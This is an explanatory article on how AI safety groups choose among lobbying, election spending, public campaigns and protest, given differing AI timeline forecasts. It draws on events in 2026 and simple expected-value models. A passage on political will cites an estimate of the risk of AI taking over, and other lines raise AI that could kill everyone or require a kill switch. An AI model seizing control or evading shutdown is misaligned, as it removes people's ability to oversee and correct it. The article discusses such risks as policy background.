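# How AI safety organisations try to influence policy when they expect little time: advocacy groups, election spending and public outreach

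## The routes to influence and the organisations that use them

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. The work is partly technical and partly political. The political part is getting governments to set rules for the frontier companies, the few firms that build the most capable systems.

Many of the people doing the political work expect AI to match people at most intellectual work within a few years, and some expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, soon afterwards. *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by AI Futures Project, a small American research group, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments take no decisive action to delay it. Others are much less sure. The summary of Michael Dickens's review for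 the research organisation Rethink Priorities gives a 25 to 75 per cent chance of transformative AI within five to ten years. Even the lower end of that range leaves little time by the standards of legislation. Dickens writes that researchers would ideally spend ten or twenty years working towards a consensus on how to govern AI before advocates campaigned for it, but he thinks that would probably be too late.

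Forecasters in this field mainly make predictions about AI and its effects, while advocates mainly try to get particular policies adopted. Some people move between the two roles. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress, before he joined the AI Futures Project, which became known for a forecast. Advocates can use inside strategies, persuading decision-makers privately, or outside strategies, building public pressure on them. Most movements use both, according to *AI safety advocacy*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

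### Four routes

Lobbying is the attempt to influence specific legislation. Lobbyists target legislators, their staff and anyone with a veto, usually through meetings, draft clauses, proposed amendments and coalitions of groups that endorse a bill. Urging the public to contact legislators about a bill is called grassroots lobbying. In California, getting from a first bill to a narrower law took about nineteen months. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB-1047, which would have required safety testing before release, in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it seven months later. By January 2025, Wiener and the advocacy groups behind him had a placeholder for a successor, SB-53, which the governor signed that September. 80,000 Hours credits the speed of the second attempt to the coalition and drafting left over from the first, so a group starting from nothing would probably need longer.

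Election spending also targets legislators, by changing who holds the seat or what the holder fears. Most of the money pays for campaigning aimed at voters through super PACs, committees that may spend without limit if they do not coordinate with a candidate. In August 2025 investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with more than $100 million behind it, to support candidates who favoured the industry's agenda and oppose those who did not. A rival network, Public First, backs candidates who want binding rules for frontier companies. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports, from a tracker of official filings, that AI-focused super PACs on all sides had spent $72.3 million by 6 November 2026. The election calendar limits how quickly this spending can change who holds a seat. Leading the Future's first general election came fifteen months after its launch,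 and the winners do not take their seats until January 2027. A sitting legislator may respond to the threat of spending well before an election, though outsiders can rarely observe that.

A third group of campaigners addresses the general public through books, open letters, polls, videos and scenarios. According to 80,000 Hours, mass communication also reaches insiders indirectly, since legislative staff and AI company employees spend a lot of time on Twitter and Substack. These campaigns can attract attention within days. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely. Its signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg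 Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). In a national poll that FLI released with the statement, 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree it is safe and controllable, according to FLI's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The poll was a campaigner's own, however, and respondents gave up nothing by agreeing. Reaching one powerful reader can matter more than winning broad agreement in a poll. Vice President JD Vance, for example, read *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's first scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It is much harder to say how long attention takes to become law, if it ever does, because so many other people are talking about AI at the same time.

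Organised supporters are people who repeatedly act together, by calling their representatives, meeting them in their districts, marching, boycotting products or standing outside a company's offices. They aim to show legislators that their own constituents care, and companies that customers, staff and neighbours do. PauseAI UK, one such group, wants to turn "loose public concern into a focused political force". Supporters who are already organised can move quickly, as in 2025, when child safety advocates, state officials, artists and AI safety groups together defeated a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. But organising them is slow. Joseph Miller, the head of PauseAI UK, is encouraged by the British abolitionists, but they needed twenty years, from 1787 to 1807, to end the slave trade. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* points out that this would be too slow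 for anyone who expects human-level AI soon. PauseAI UK has described its protests as doubling in size every seven months. A reader replying to the group calculated that, at that rate, five to ten dedicated volunteers would take about six years to become 10,000.

### From private persuasion to open campaigning

Before 2023 the field relied mostly on research and on what Transformer calls the "inside game", in which people worried about AI took jobs at frontier companies, in government and at think tanks, and argued for caution from there. This approach produced its largest results just as some of its practitioners were beginning to consider other methods. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 included transparency requirements for AI developers. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which hired technical staff from the leading companies to test their models. The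 European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, included testing and transparency requirements that safety advocates had championed.

Those gains proved fragile. President Trump rescinded the executive order, and the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Officials had granted most of these gains without much public demand, so they lost little politically by taking them back.

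Open campaigning began in March 2023, when FLI published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. According to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, the letter inspired the name of PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht that May and which held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. A separate American organisation, PauseAI US, followed, led by Holly Elmore. In 2024 two activists whom Elmore had expelled for wanting to break the law founded Stop AI in San Francisco. Its members chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's offices in February 2025, and the San Francisco District Attorney later tried a protester before a jury. In Washington, the Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress openly on catastrophic risk until it ran out of money in 2025. It announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77* that it was winding down.

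When Leading the Future launched that August, no safety group could match the industry's money, which strengthened the case for recruiting large numbers of supporters. Within weeks, activists in the Bay Area, Britain and India were on hunger strike against superintelligence. One of them spent a week on strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices.

By 2026 even forecasters were making recommendations. The AI Futures Project presented *AI 2040* as a plan, "not a prediction", and its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, according to the project's blog. Campaigning had also spread well beyond the AI safety field. Three weeks after the testimony, Irreplaceable, a non-profit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists had launched in August, held walkouts across 50 American cities and college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development.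 KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports that only about two dozen people turned up outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco.

The policy writer Anton Leicht objected to the change, arguing that a popular movement would be taken over by people with cruder messages and would damage the reputations of serious organisations by association. Others feared that AI would become a partisan issue, as climate change has in the United States. Dickens favours more advocacy but believes that telling people how important AI would be has in the past encouraged them to build it.

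### Who asks for what

The groups in the table below recur throughout this subject. All but the Center for AI Policy were still operating in 2026.

| Organisation | Main route | Request | Base | Latest activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Forecasts and scenarios for officials and the public | Delay superintelligence to 2040 | US | Senate testimony, September 2026 |
| Center for AI Policy | Lobbying Congress | Licensing of advanced AI | US | Closed in 2025 |
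| Encode | Lobbying, federal and state | Transparency and accountability laws such as SB-53 | US | On 80,000 Hours' list of leading groups |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Lobbying Congress | Federal rules on consumer, security and frontier risks; no override of state laws | US | On 80,000 Hours' list of leading groups |
| ControlAI | Briefing legislators; mass communication | Global prohibition on superintelligence | UK; also works in US, Canada and Germany | Expanding its briefings, March 2026 |
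| PauseAI | Organised supporters | Pause until binding international standards exist | Founded in the Netherlands; separate US body | Demonstration at the US Capitol, April 2026 |
| Stop AI | Protest and civil resistance | Permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI | US | Protesting in San Francisco, spring 2026 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Mass communication | Treaty banning superintelligence | US | Evidence to Canada's Parliament, in hearings of 2025–26 |
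| Future of Life Institute | Mass communication, lobbying, grants | Prohibition until science agrees it is safe | US | PauseAI's largest funder, April 2026 |
| Public First | Election spending | Binding rules for frontier companies | US | Midterm elections, November 2026 |
| Leading the Future | Election spending, for the industry | One federal law overriding state laws | US | Planning for 2028, November 2026 |

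The route a group takes is a poor guide to how much it wants. ControlAI seeks a worldwide ban, one of the largest requests any group makes, and pursues it largely through meetings with politicians. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices, according to ControlAI (2026). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group, has instead appealed to the public. Its leaders Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the book's website includes a call to join a *March to Stop Superintelligence* in Washington.

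Success for one of these organisations can be failure for another, especially between the industry and its critics. Leading the Future wants preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject, while Americans for Responsible Innovation works to prevent it. Such a law could override SB-53 and undo much of what Encode has achieved.

The safety groups also disagree among themselves about what, if anything, should end a ban, even when their requests sound alike. PauseAI Global says it is not asking for AI development to stop permanently, and PauseAI US combines its demand for a treaty with support for more modest federal and state safeguards. Stop AI wants a permanent ban. Axios reports that the AI Futures Project's researchers believe people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it. Their plan would have it built in 2040, with more openness from the companies and power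 spread across more firms and countries, an outcome that Stop AI's ban would rule out.

Smaller laws raise a similar difficulty. SB-53 requires frontier companies to publish their safety protocols, protect whistleblowers and report catastrophic incidents, but lets them keep building. Encode, which co-sponsored it, considers it a victory. For someone who thinks superintelligence will kill everyone, its value depends on whether weak rules lead to strong ones or reduce support for them. Dickens looked briefly at historical cases and got the impression that weak regulation leads to stronger regulation more often than not, though he found examples of both outcomes.

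The organisations are also divided over money from AI companies. Public First's largest known backer is Anthropic, itself a frontier company, which gave $40 million to the group's non-profit arm, according to Gage. Felix de Simone, the organising director of PauseAI US, complained to Transformer in 2025 that some people in AI safety still regard certain AI companies as the "good guys". In his view all of them are running the same race, which would make Anthropic one of the companies that PauseAI exists to stop.

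## Deciding what can still work when time is short

An organisation choosing between these routes needs some idea of how long it has. Forecasters disagree about that by decades.

### Where the forecasts stand

The researchers at the AI Futures Project are at the early end of the range of predictions. One milestone they forecast is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median estimate for the Automated Coder's arrival from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, he and two colleagues published another update with slightly earlier dates.

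The simplest method in the AI Futures Project's August update starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo puts it at 2, a gain of 1 over unaided work. He expects the gain to double every five months, and he thinks an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of 20, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The starting figure is uncertain. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which it thinks is too low, while Anthropic's staff put theirs at about 4 in a survey. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to the spring of 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to the autumn of 2027.

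Two other methods, one using the length of tasks AI can complete and the other using AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views. Their colleague Brendan Halstead gives a 60 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and an 80 per cent chance by January 2035.

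Besides its coding forecast, the group predicts when AI will match or beat the top human experts at nearly every intellectual task. A reader commenting on the August post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), put Kokotajlo's median for that at less than two and a half years away, which means before early 2029.

The panel surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expects a much longer wait. In April and May the institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.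 On the same assumption, experts gave a 25 per cent chance of it happening by 2039. Multiplying that by the 80 per cent gives an overall chance of roughly 20 per cent.

Different definitions probably explain little of this gap, since Kokotajlo's date is for AI that matches the very best experts. The AI Futures Project estimates that progress has run at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in its scenario *AI 2027*. The institute's experts expected the best AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, but METR already measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. That is some reason to think these experts underrate the pace of progress, although performance on software tasks is weak evidence about other occupations.

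If Kokotajlo's dates are right, a group that starts work on a bill now has about as long before AI automates coding as California took to get from SB-1047 to SB-53, but it probably has decades if the panel's dates are right. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have clarified that they are forecasting what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without governments slowing it down, so advocates who won a slowdown would have more time.

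### Adding up the deadlines

An organisation need not bet on one date. It can list several possible deadlines, estimate the probability of each, and multiply that by the chance that a route has succeeded by then. Adding the results gives the route's overall chance of succeeding in time:

chance of success in time = Σ P(deadline) × P(success by that deadline)

Suppose an organisation is choosing between lobbying and building a movement, and the deadline may be 2, 5 or 12 years away. All the numbers in this example are invented.

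| Route | Success by 2 years | By 5 years | By 12 years | Total with weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | Total with weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 5% | 7% | 8% | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| Movement | 1% | 8% | 20% | 10.7% | 4.3% |

With the first set of weights, lobbying scores 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.8 per cent. The movement scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.4 × 20 = 10.7 per cent, mostly from the 12-year deadline. With the second set, which reflects the view that time is probably very short, lobbying scores higher than the movement.

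On these numbers, only a strong belief in short timelines favours lobbying. If the five-year deadline keeps a weight of 0.2, lobbying leads only when the two-year deadline has a weight above about 0.61. Halstead's forecast gives weights of roughly 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, if one treats automated coding as the deadline and rounds his dates to fit the table. With those weights, lobbying totals 6.0 per cent and the movement 6.2 per cent, a difference too small to favour either.

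The chances of success matter as much as the weights, and nobody has good data on them. If the movement's chance at 12 years were 10 per cent instead of 20, its total with the first set of weights would fall to 6.7 per cent, just below lobbying's. Two people with the same timelines can therefore reasonably choose different routes if they estimate these chances differently.

The calculation leaves out several things, including the harm a failed campaign can do, for instance by making AI a partisan issue or discrediting the people who try next. Since most campaigns fail, even a small harm from each failure adds up. If each failure of the movement did a twentieth as much harm as a success did good, the movement's 10.7 per cent would fall to about 6.2 per cent, again behind lobbying, assuming failed lobbying did no harm.

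The routes can also make one another more effective. Legislators may listen more closely to a lobbyist when their constituents have been calling, and a movement that wins their attention needs someone who can draft a law. So an organisation, or a group of them, might do better by dividing its effort than by putting everything into the route with the higher total.

The example also counts every success as equal and permanent. A transparency law and a ban on superintelligence would each count as one success, and so would an executive order that the next president rescinds.

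### Policy windows and September 2026

In the table, success becomes steadily more likely over the years, but in practice legislatures often pass laws in bursts. The political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drawing on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s.

Kingdon described three streams that run largely independently of one another. The first consists of problems that officials have come to think they should address, often after a disaster. The second consists of proposals, which specialists draft, criticise and revise for years whether or not anyone in power is interested. The third is politics, which covers elections, the national mood and the pressure of organised interests. A policy window opens when a problem suddenly seems urgent or when politics changes.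 A new law then becomes possible if somebody can offer a ready proposal as a solution to the problem while politicians are willing to act. Windows soon close because officials feel they have dealt with the matter, fail to agree and give up, or turn to something else, so there is rarely time to develop a proposal from scratch.

Having to wait for a window to pass legislation matters more to people who expect little time. Suppose a window for AI legislation has a one in three chance of opening in any year. A group with five years left has an 87 per cent chance of seeing at least one. A group with two years left has a 56 per cent chance and may get only one attempt.

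A window of this kind seemed to open in September 2026. In the second week, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported a surge in public attention to AI risk. On 14 September, AI-related shares fell worldwide after the leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) quotes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, using Kingdon's term: "The AI policy window is open, for now."

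Congress already had drafts to work from. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) had described a House draft in June. In the Senate, the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that Gold's sources considered the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the text. The negotiators wanted to place a duty of care on AI developers (an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm) and to let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

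The talks ran into trouble almost at once, as senators disagreed about how far to go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 11 September). Five days later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for acting before the midterm elections as "essentially shut". The Republican senator John Kennedy was still trying to pass a narrow bill requiring a "kill switch" that companies would control themselves, but he thought anything broader was impossible before the elections. By 29 September the bipartisan talks had stalled, and Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

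The dispute was partly over enforcement. According to a Punchbowl story summarised in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, Anthropic pressed for public disclosure of risks and objected to a continuing power for the Commerce Department to obtain injunctions. The three senators had been close to proposing their bill before those disagreements put it on hold.

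The White House moved faster. On the day the Senate talks stalled, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December the administration announced the first deadlines for carrying it out. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

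Safety groups got little of what they had asked for. On 16 September, the day Everett and Gold described the window as nearly shut, twenty organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders. They included Encode, the Future of Life Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), which published the letter. They wanted other people's bills to include binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits, and to leave states free to go further than Congress. Of these requests, the Accord comes closest to meeting the one for audits, but the companies' commitment is voluntary, and the signatories had already argued that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow. State laws survived for the time being because the bill that would have overridden them stalled.

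The AI Futures Project had already published *How to pace the US frontier* on 5 August, a month before Coxon resigned. It presents the work as tentative proposals for domestic regulation. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee the day after the Accord.

The largest request also reached Congress, where Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It is close to what ControlAI has sought, though only for one country, and it has not become law. By November Casar was describing a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Dickens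 had listed that narrower ban among the policies he would like to see, arguing that it would not affect most of the progress people care about.

Kingdon's account fits these events fairly well. The problem had become urgent and proposals were plentiful, but politicians could not agree on one with an election seven weeks away. Still, this is a weak test, because someone who believes in policy windows can explain either a new law or a failure by whether the three streams met. The Senate bill also predated the resignation, so nobody can tell how much the surge of attention helped it. The attention may even have made agreement harder, since Sanders and others were by then asking for far more than the bill contained.

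The elections have given advocates a more predictable chance to pass legislation. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and their senators are already debating how to regulate AI quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches are waiting in committee, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Any of them would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. This time, advocates have known the date in advance and have had two months to agree on a text.

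### Is political will the bottleneck?

Congress may have had enough ideas in September but lacked the will to act on them. The head of the French think tank CeSIA had already made this argument in general terms by early July, in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026).

He begins with measures that specialists already recommend but companies do not take. The safety group SaferAI gave Anthropic the highest score of any company for managing risk, 35 per cent. A company that adopted every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry would score 59 per cent. Competition discourages companies from closing that gap themselves, so governments would have to make them. But he estimates that most of the officials who could do so have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. He counts 40 members of the US Congress, about 7 per cent, who have publicly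 discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and about three who would push for safety even if it harmed their own interests.

He blames the field for part of this. The United States has about 3.6 AI governance researchers for every advocate, and funders regard a second group visiting the same officials as duplication, although officials usually need to hear a message several times from different people. Meanwhile, of the 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with companies and 12 with civil society, according to figures he takes from Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying. He concludes that an extra hour of advocacy now does more good than an extra hour of research, but he warns readers to discount his view because his own organisation does advocacy.

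Dickens reaches a similar conclusion. He gives a quick estimate in his review that work to get safety policies adopted receives less than a tenth as much funding as research.

There are good replies to this argument. Even if the ratio of researchers to advocates is accurate, we can't infer from it what the ratio should be, since one excellent lobbyist might use the work of ten researchers. The failure in September was also partly due to policy design. Senators who agreed that AI was dangerous still had to decide who could block a model, what companies must disclose and whether states could go further. More political will might have pushed them to compromise, but better answers to those questions might have too.

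The second reply is that some of the necessary knowledge does not exist yet. CeSIA's head accepts that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence reliably safe, but he thinks this strengthens his case, because political will would give people time to find out. He cites a tentative estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the risk of AI taking over falls from about 45 per cent in roughly today's conditions to about 7 per cent under a strong international agreement with a slowdown. Greenblatt has since lowered his estimate of that effect. Such an agreement would also need more research. Dickens, who favours a moratorium, says the infrastructure needed to enforce one is among the questions that deserve more attention.

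A third objection is that advocacy can do harm. Failed research mostly wastes effort, whereas bad advocacy can turn a party against the whole subject or lock in a poor law. CeSIA's head answers that AI policy is already partisan and the existing rules are already flawed, but this is a weak answer because both could get worse. Dickens argues more convincingly that nobody can win a policy without advocating for it, so advocates have to take the risk at some point, and waiting makes sense only if there is reason to expect advocacy to be safer later. He also thinks the evidence on peaceful protest counts against a general fear of backfire, but he admits that people he respects believe advocacy backfires by default, and that he does not understand why.

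The argument is strongest for modest measures such as independent audits and incident reporting, which specialists know roughly how to do but governments have not required. It is weaker for an international halt, which would need far more political will and a way to check that every country was complying.

### Preparing for early and late deadlines

Some people who think short timelines are likely believe that most of the field should plan for them, even though those timelines may be wrong. They argue that fewer people are preparing for an early deadline, that the danger is greater if AI arrives before anyone is ready, and that it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles the present one. They also expect work done for an early deadline to be more useful if the deadline turns out to be late than work done for a late deadline would be if it turned out to be early. SB-53 is an example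 that supports this view, since it drew on the work left over from SB-1047.

One argument for building slowly is that the early forecasts may be wrong. Even Halstead gives a one in five chance that AI will not have automated coding by 2035, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a much higher one. Someone who thinks a ten-year project has a one in five chance of arriving too late should discount its value by only a fifth. Some work is also hard to rush. Organisers need time to learn what other communities care about before asking them to join a campaign, and legislators usually come to trust an adviser over several bills. A group that tells everyone the deadline is 2028 may also find it harder to get a hearing in 2030 if that prediction proves wrong.

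Much of the work is useful whether time is short or long. A finished draft bill, a coalition that has agreed on its terms and a list of supporters in each district would all help in January 2027 and, with some revision, probably still help in 2035. The two views conflict mainly over how much money to keep in reserve. A group convinced that it has two years should spend nearly everything in that time, but if it is wrong, it may no longer exist at the next chance to influence policy. The Center for AI Policy, for example, had closed by September 2026, when senators were finally negotiating over catastrophic risk.

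Disagreements between forecasters do not always affect such choices. Eli Lifland, whose dates are later than Kokotajlo's, pointed out in a reply to a comment on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that if one of them expected a milestone in one day and the other in ten, they would still do much the same things. A single organisation with one budget would find it harder to combine a two-year plan with a twelve-year plan, and Anton Leicht has proposed that each organisation bet on a single prediction.

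## Dividing the work between forecasters and advocates

Few lobbyists have time to model AI progress, so an organisation that wants to base its strategy on one prediction about AI usually has to rely on someone else's. Professional forecasters, in turn, rarely lobby. Some people in AI safety consider this a sensible division of labour. Others find it strange that forecasters who think a catastrophe is likely, and whose readers include the vice president, do not campaign to prevent it.

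A forecasting organisation can publish its forecasts and leave other people to act on them. It can also publish recommendations, and it can campaign for them by lobbying or organising the public.

### What each arrangement offers

The Forecasting Research Institute does almost nothing but forecasting. People who disagree about policy can all use its numbers, since a senator who opposes regulation can accept a median date of 2050 without wondering which bill the institute favours. The institute also loses little by revising a forecast, because no campaign depends on the old one. And a US charity that publishes only forecasts can largely ignore the legal limit on lobbying. The drawback is that the forecasts may not lead anyone to act. Their influence, like that of public statistics, is diffuse and hard to measure.

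An official who believes a frightening forecast will probably ask what to do about it. Forecasters who have spent months working through a scenario may be able to help, because they may have noticed things that policy specialists have not. While Daniel Kokotajlo was at OpenAI, he wrote an unpublished scenario in which one company pulled ahead of the rest. He realised that the companies a few months behind would then have an interest in calling for safety rules, as he told Jasmine Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025). An advocate could use that insight to decide which companies to approach, and when. But if a forecaster recommends a policy, readers may suspect that the forecast was written to support it. Charities also have to take more care with recommendations than with forecasts, because some recommendations count as lobbying.

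An organisation that both forecasts and campaigns does not have to wait for someone else to pick up its work, which matters if there are only two years left. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders' book also calls on readers to march, is perhaps the nearest example. But few people are good at both jobs. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy until it closed in 2025, describes the best advocates as extroverts who can quickly work out what a stranger is feeling, and he doubts that many people who choose to spend their days reading and writing are like that. Full-time lobbyists also learn which version of a pitch works by watching politicians' faces, and a researcher who visits Congress a few times a year gets much less of this practice.

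Incentives are probably a bigger problem than skill. Good forecasters change their forecasts when the evidence changes, but a campaign that has recruited thousands of people by telling them AI will arrive in 2028 can't easily tell them a year later that 2031 is more likely. This could skew its forecasts even if its staff are honest, because they may look harder for evidence that time is short. A charity that wanted to lobby on a large scale would also usually need a second legal body.

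### Counting researchers and advocates

Green-Lowe argued in 2025 that the AI governance field had divided its people badly between research and advocacy. He estimated that the United States had 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

He classified people by job title, using organisations' websites and some information from LinkedIn. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and communications directors, engagement specialists and government relations staff as advocates. He divided managers' time between the two categories according to the staff they supervised, and support and fundraising staff's time according to the balance of research and advocacy at their organisation. He counted anyone who seemed to spend only half their time on AI governance as half a person.

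He left out government employees, most students, professors with no tie to a policy institute or advocacy group, everyone working on technical safety, and people who wanted to leave AI entirely to the companies. He also left out organisations devoted to recruitment, fundraising or conferences, and all British organisations, though three of the British ones employed 64 researchers between them whose work Americans could use. He excluded the ten staff of his own organisation and the 22 staff of Epoch AI, a research group that mainly studies trends in AI capabilities. Counting his own staff as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1, and counting Epoch's as researchers would raise it to about 4.0.

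Job titles are a crude guide, since some researchers also brief officials. Green-Lowe allowed for this by assuming that every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and did it half as well as a professional. That gives about 180 researchers to 65 advocates, still nearly three to one. The true numbers would be equal only if he had misclassified about 73 advocates as researchers, more than a third of everyone he put in that group.

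Green-Lowe did not publish his list of names because many organisations in the field prefer to keep a low profile, so outsiders can't check his judgements without asking him for it. He also had an interest in the answer, because most of the field's institutional donors had refused to fund the Center for AI Policy and he wanted money to move from research to advocacy. Still, the imbalance he found is probably too large for bias to explain, and anyone could repeat the exercise from public sources in a few hours.

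The count's age is now a bigger weakness. Green-Lowe made it before the super PACs launched and before much of the past year's campaigning, so the balance has probably moved towards advocacy since, though it is hard to say how far. The head of CeSIA was still using the 3.6 ratio in July 2026.

### When supporting work pays

Green-Lowe thinks there should be more advocates than researchers. In his view, the aim of AI governance is to change AI companies' incentives. Advocates work on that directly, while researchers mostly contribute by making advocates more effective, so each researcher's value depends on how many advocates there are.

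He compares this to building houses on a large plot of land. A crew of 1,000 can easily spare one person to survey the ground, because the surveyor only has to make the other 999 about 0.1 per cent more productive to make up for not building. In a crew of two, the surveyor would have to double the other person's output.

The same reasoning can be put as a formula. Suppose there are A advocates and R researchers, and each researcher raises every advocate's effectiveness by a fixed amount c:

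total effect = A × (1 + cR)

One more advocate adds 1 + cR and one more researcher adds cA, where R is the number of researchers and A the number of advocates. With Green-Lowe's figures and a c of 1 per cent, another advocate adds about 3.0 and another researcher about 0.56. If researchers are more useful, c is higher and the relative gap is narrower, but the next advocate still adds at least 3.6 times as much as the next researcher, because there are already 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

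Green-Lowe adds that much of the research is several steps away from any law. A general prediction about AI might help someone who criticises policies, that critic might help someone who drafts them, and the drafter might help an advocate promote the draft to Congress. By this reasoning, each team should be larger than the one supporting it, and there should be very few forecasters.

The formula leaves out some things that favour research. It counts every advocate as equally useful, although the hundredth lobbyist may visit offices that the other ninety-nine have already visited. It also counts research as useful only to current advocates, but a good paper on how to verify a treaty could help officials who never meet an advocate, or a campaign that starts in five years.

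Advocates may also need research to know what to campaign for. Green-Lowe himself recalls that in 2021 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, one of the field's main funders, saw no consensus even on whether speeding up AI would be good or bad. A large team of advocates hired that year might have campaigned for the wrong thing. By 2023 Muehlhauser tentatively favoured some specific policies.

The value of more research depends on how sure advocates already are that their policy is right. Suppose a policy does one unit of good if it is right and one unit of harm if it is wrong. A policy with a 60 per cent chance of being right has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If research leads advocates to a policy with a 70 per cent chance, the expected value doubles to 0.4, which is as good as doubling the number of advocates. But a policy with a 95 per cent chance already has an expected value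 of 0.9, so more research can add at most 0.1.

Green-Lowe believes that the best policies are already near the top of that range. He wants to require companies to get a second opinion before they deploy a billion-dollar model, whether from an insurer, an auditor, a regulator, a lawyer or an internal safety researcher with whistleblower protection. He points out that we can conclude that some regulation is better than none without knowing whether superintelligence will come in 2027, 2037 or 2047. That argument is persuasive for second opinions, since requiring them by mistake would mostly cause some delay and expense. A mistaken ban on superintelligence could do far more harm, so there is a better case for doing more research before campaigning for one.

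Green-Lowe seems right that some governance researchers should have moved into advocacy in 2025, but this does not mean that forecasters should have been among them. The AI Futures Project lists seven staff, in a field where he counted more than 250 people, and his own argument allows for a few specialists who work far from the central task.

### Turning forecasts into political plans

In *Powerless Predictions* (2025), Anton Leicht describes a pipeline from forecasts, through political strategy, to drafting and advocacy. He thinks the forecasts are good and a decent number of people now do policy work, but almost nobody works out what the forecasts imply for political plans. Some policy professionals told him that this work happens in secret. He doubts it, because past campaigns show so little sign of it and safety advocates have rarely hidden their plans.

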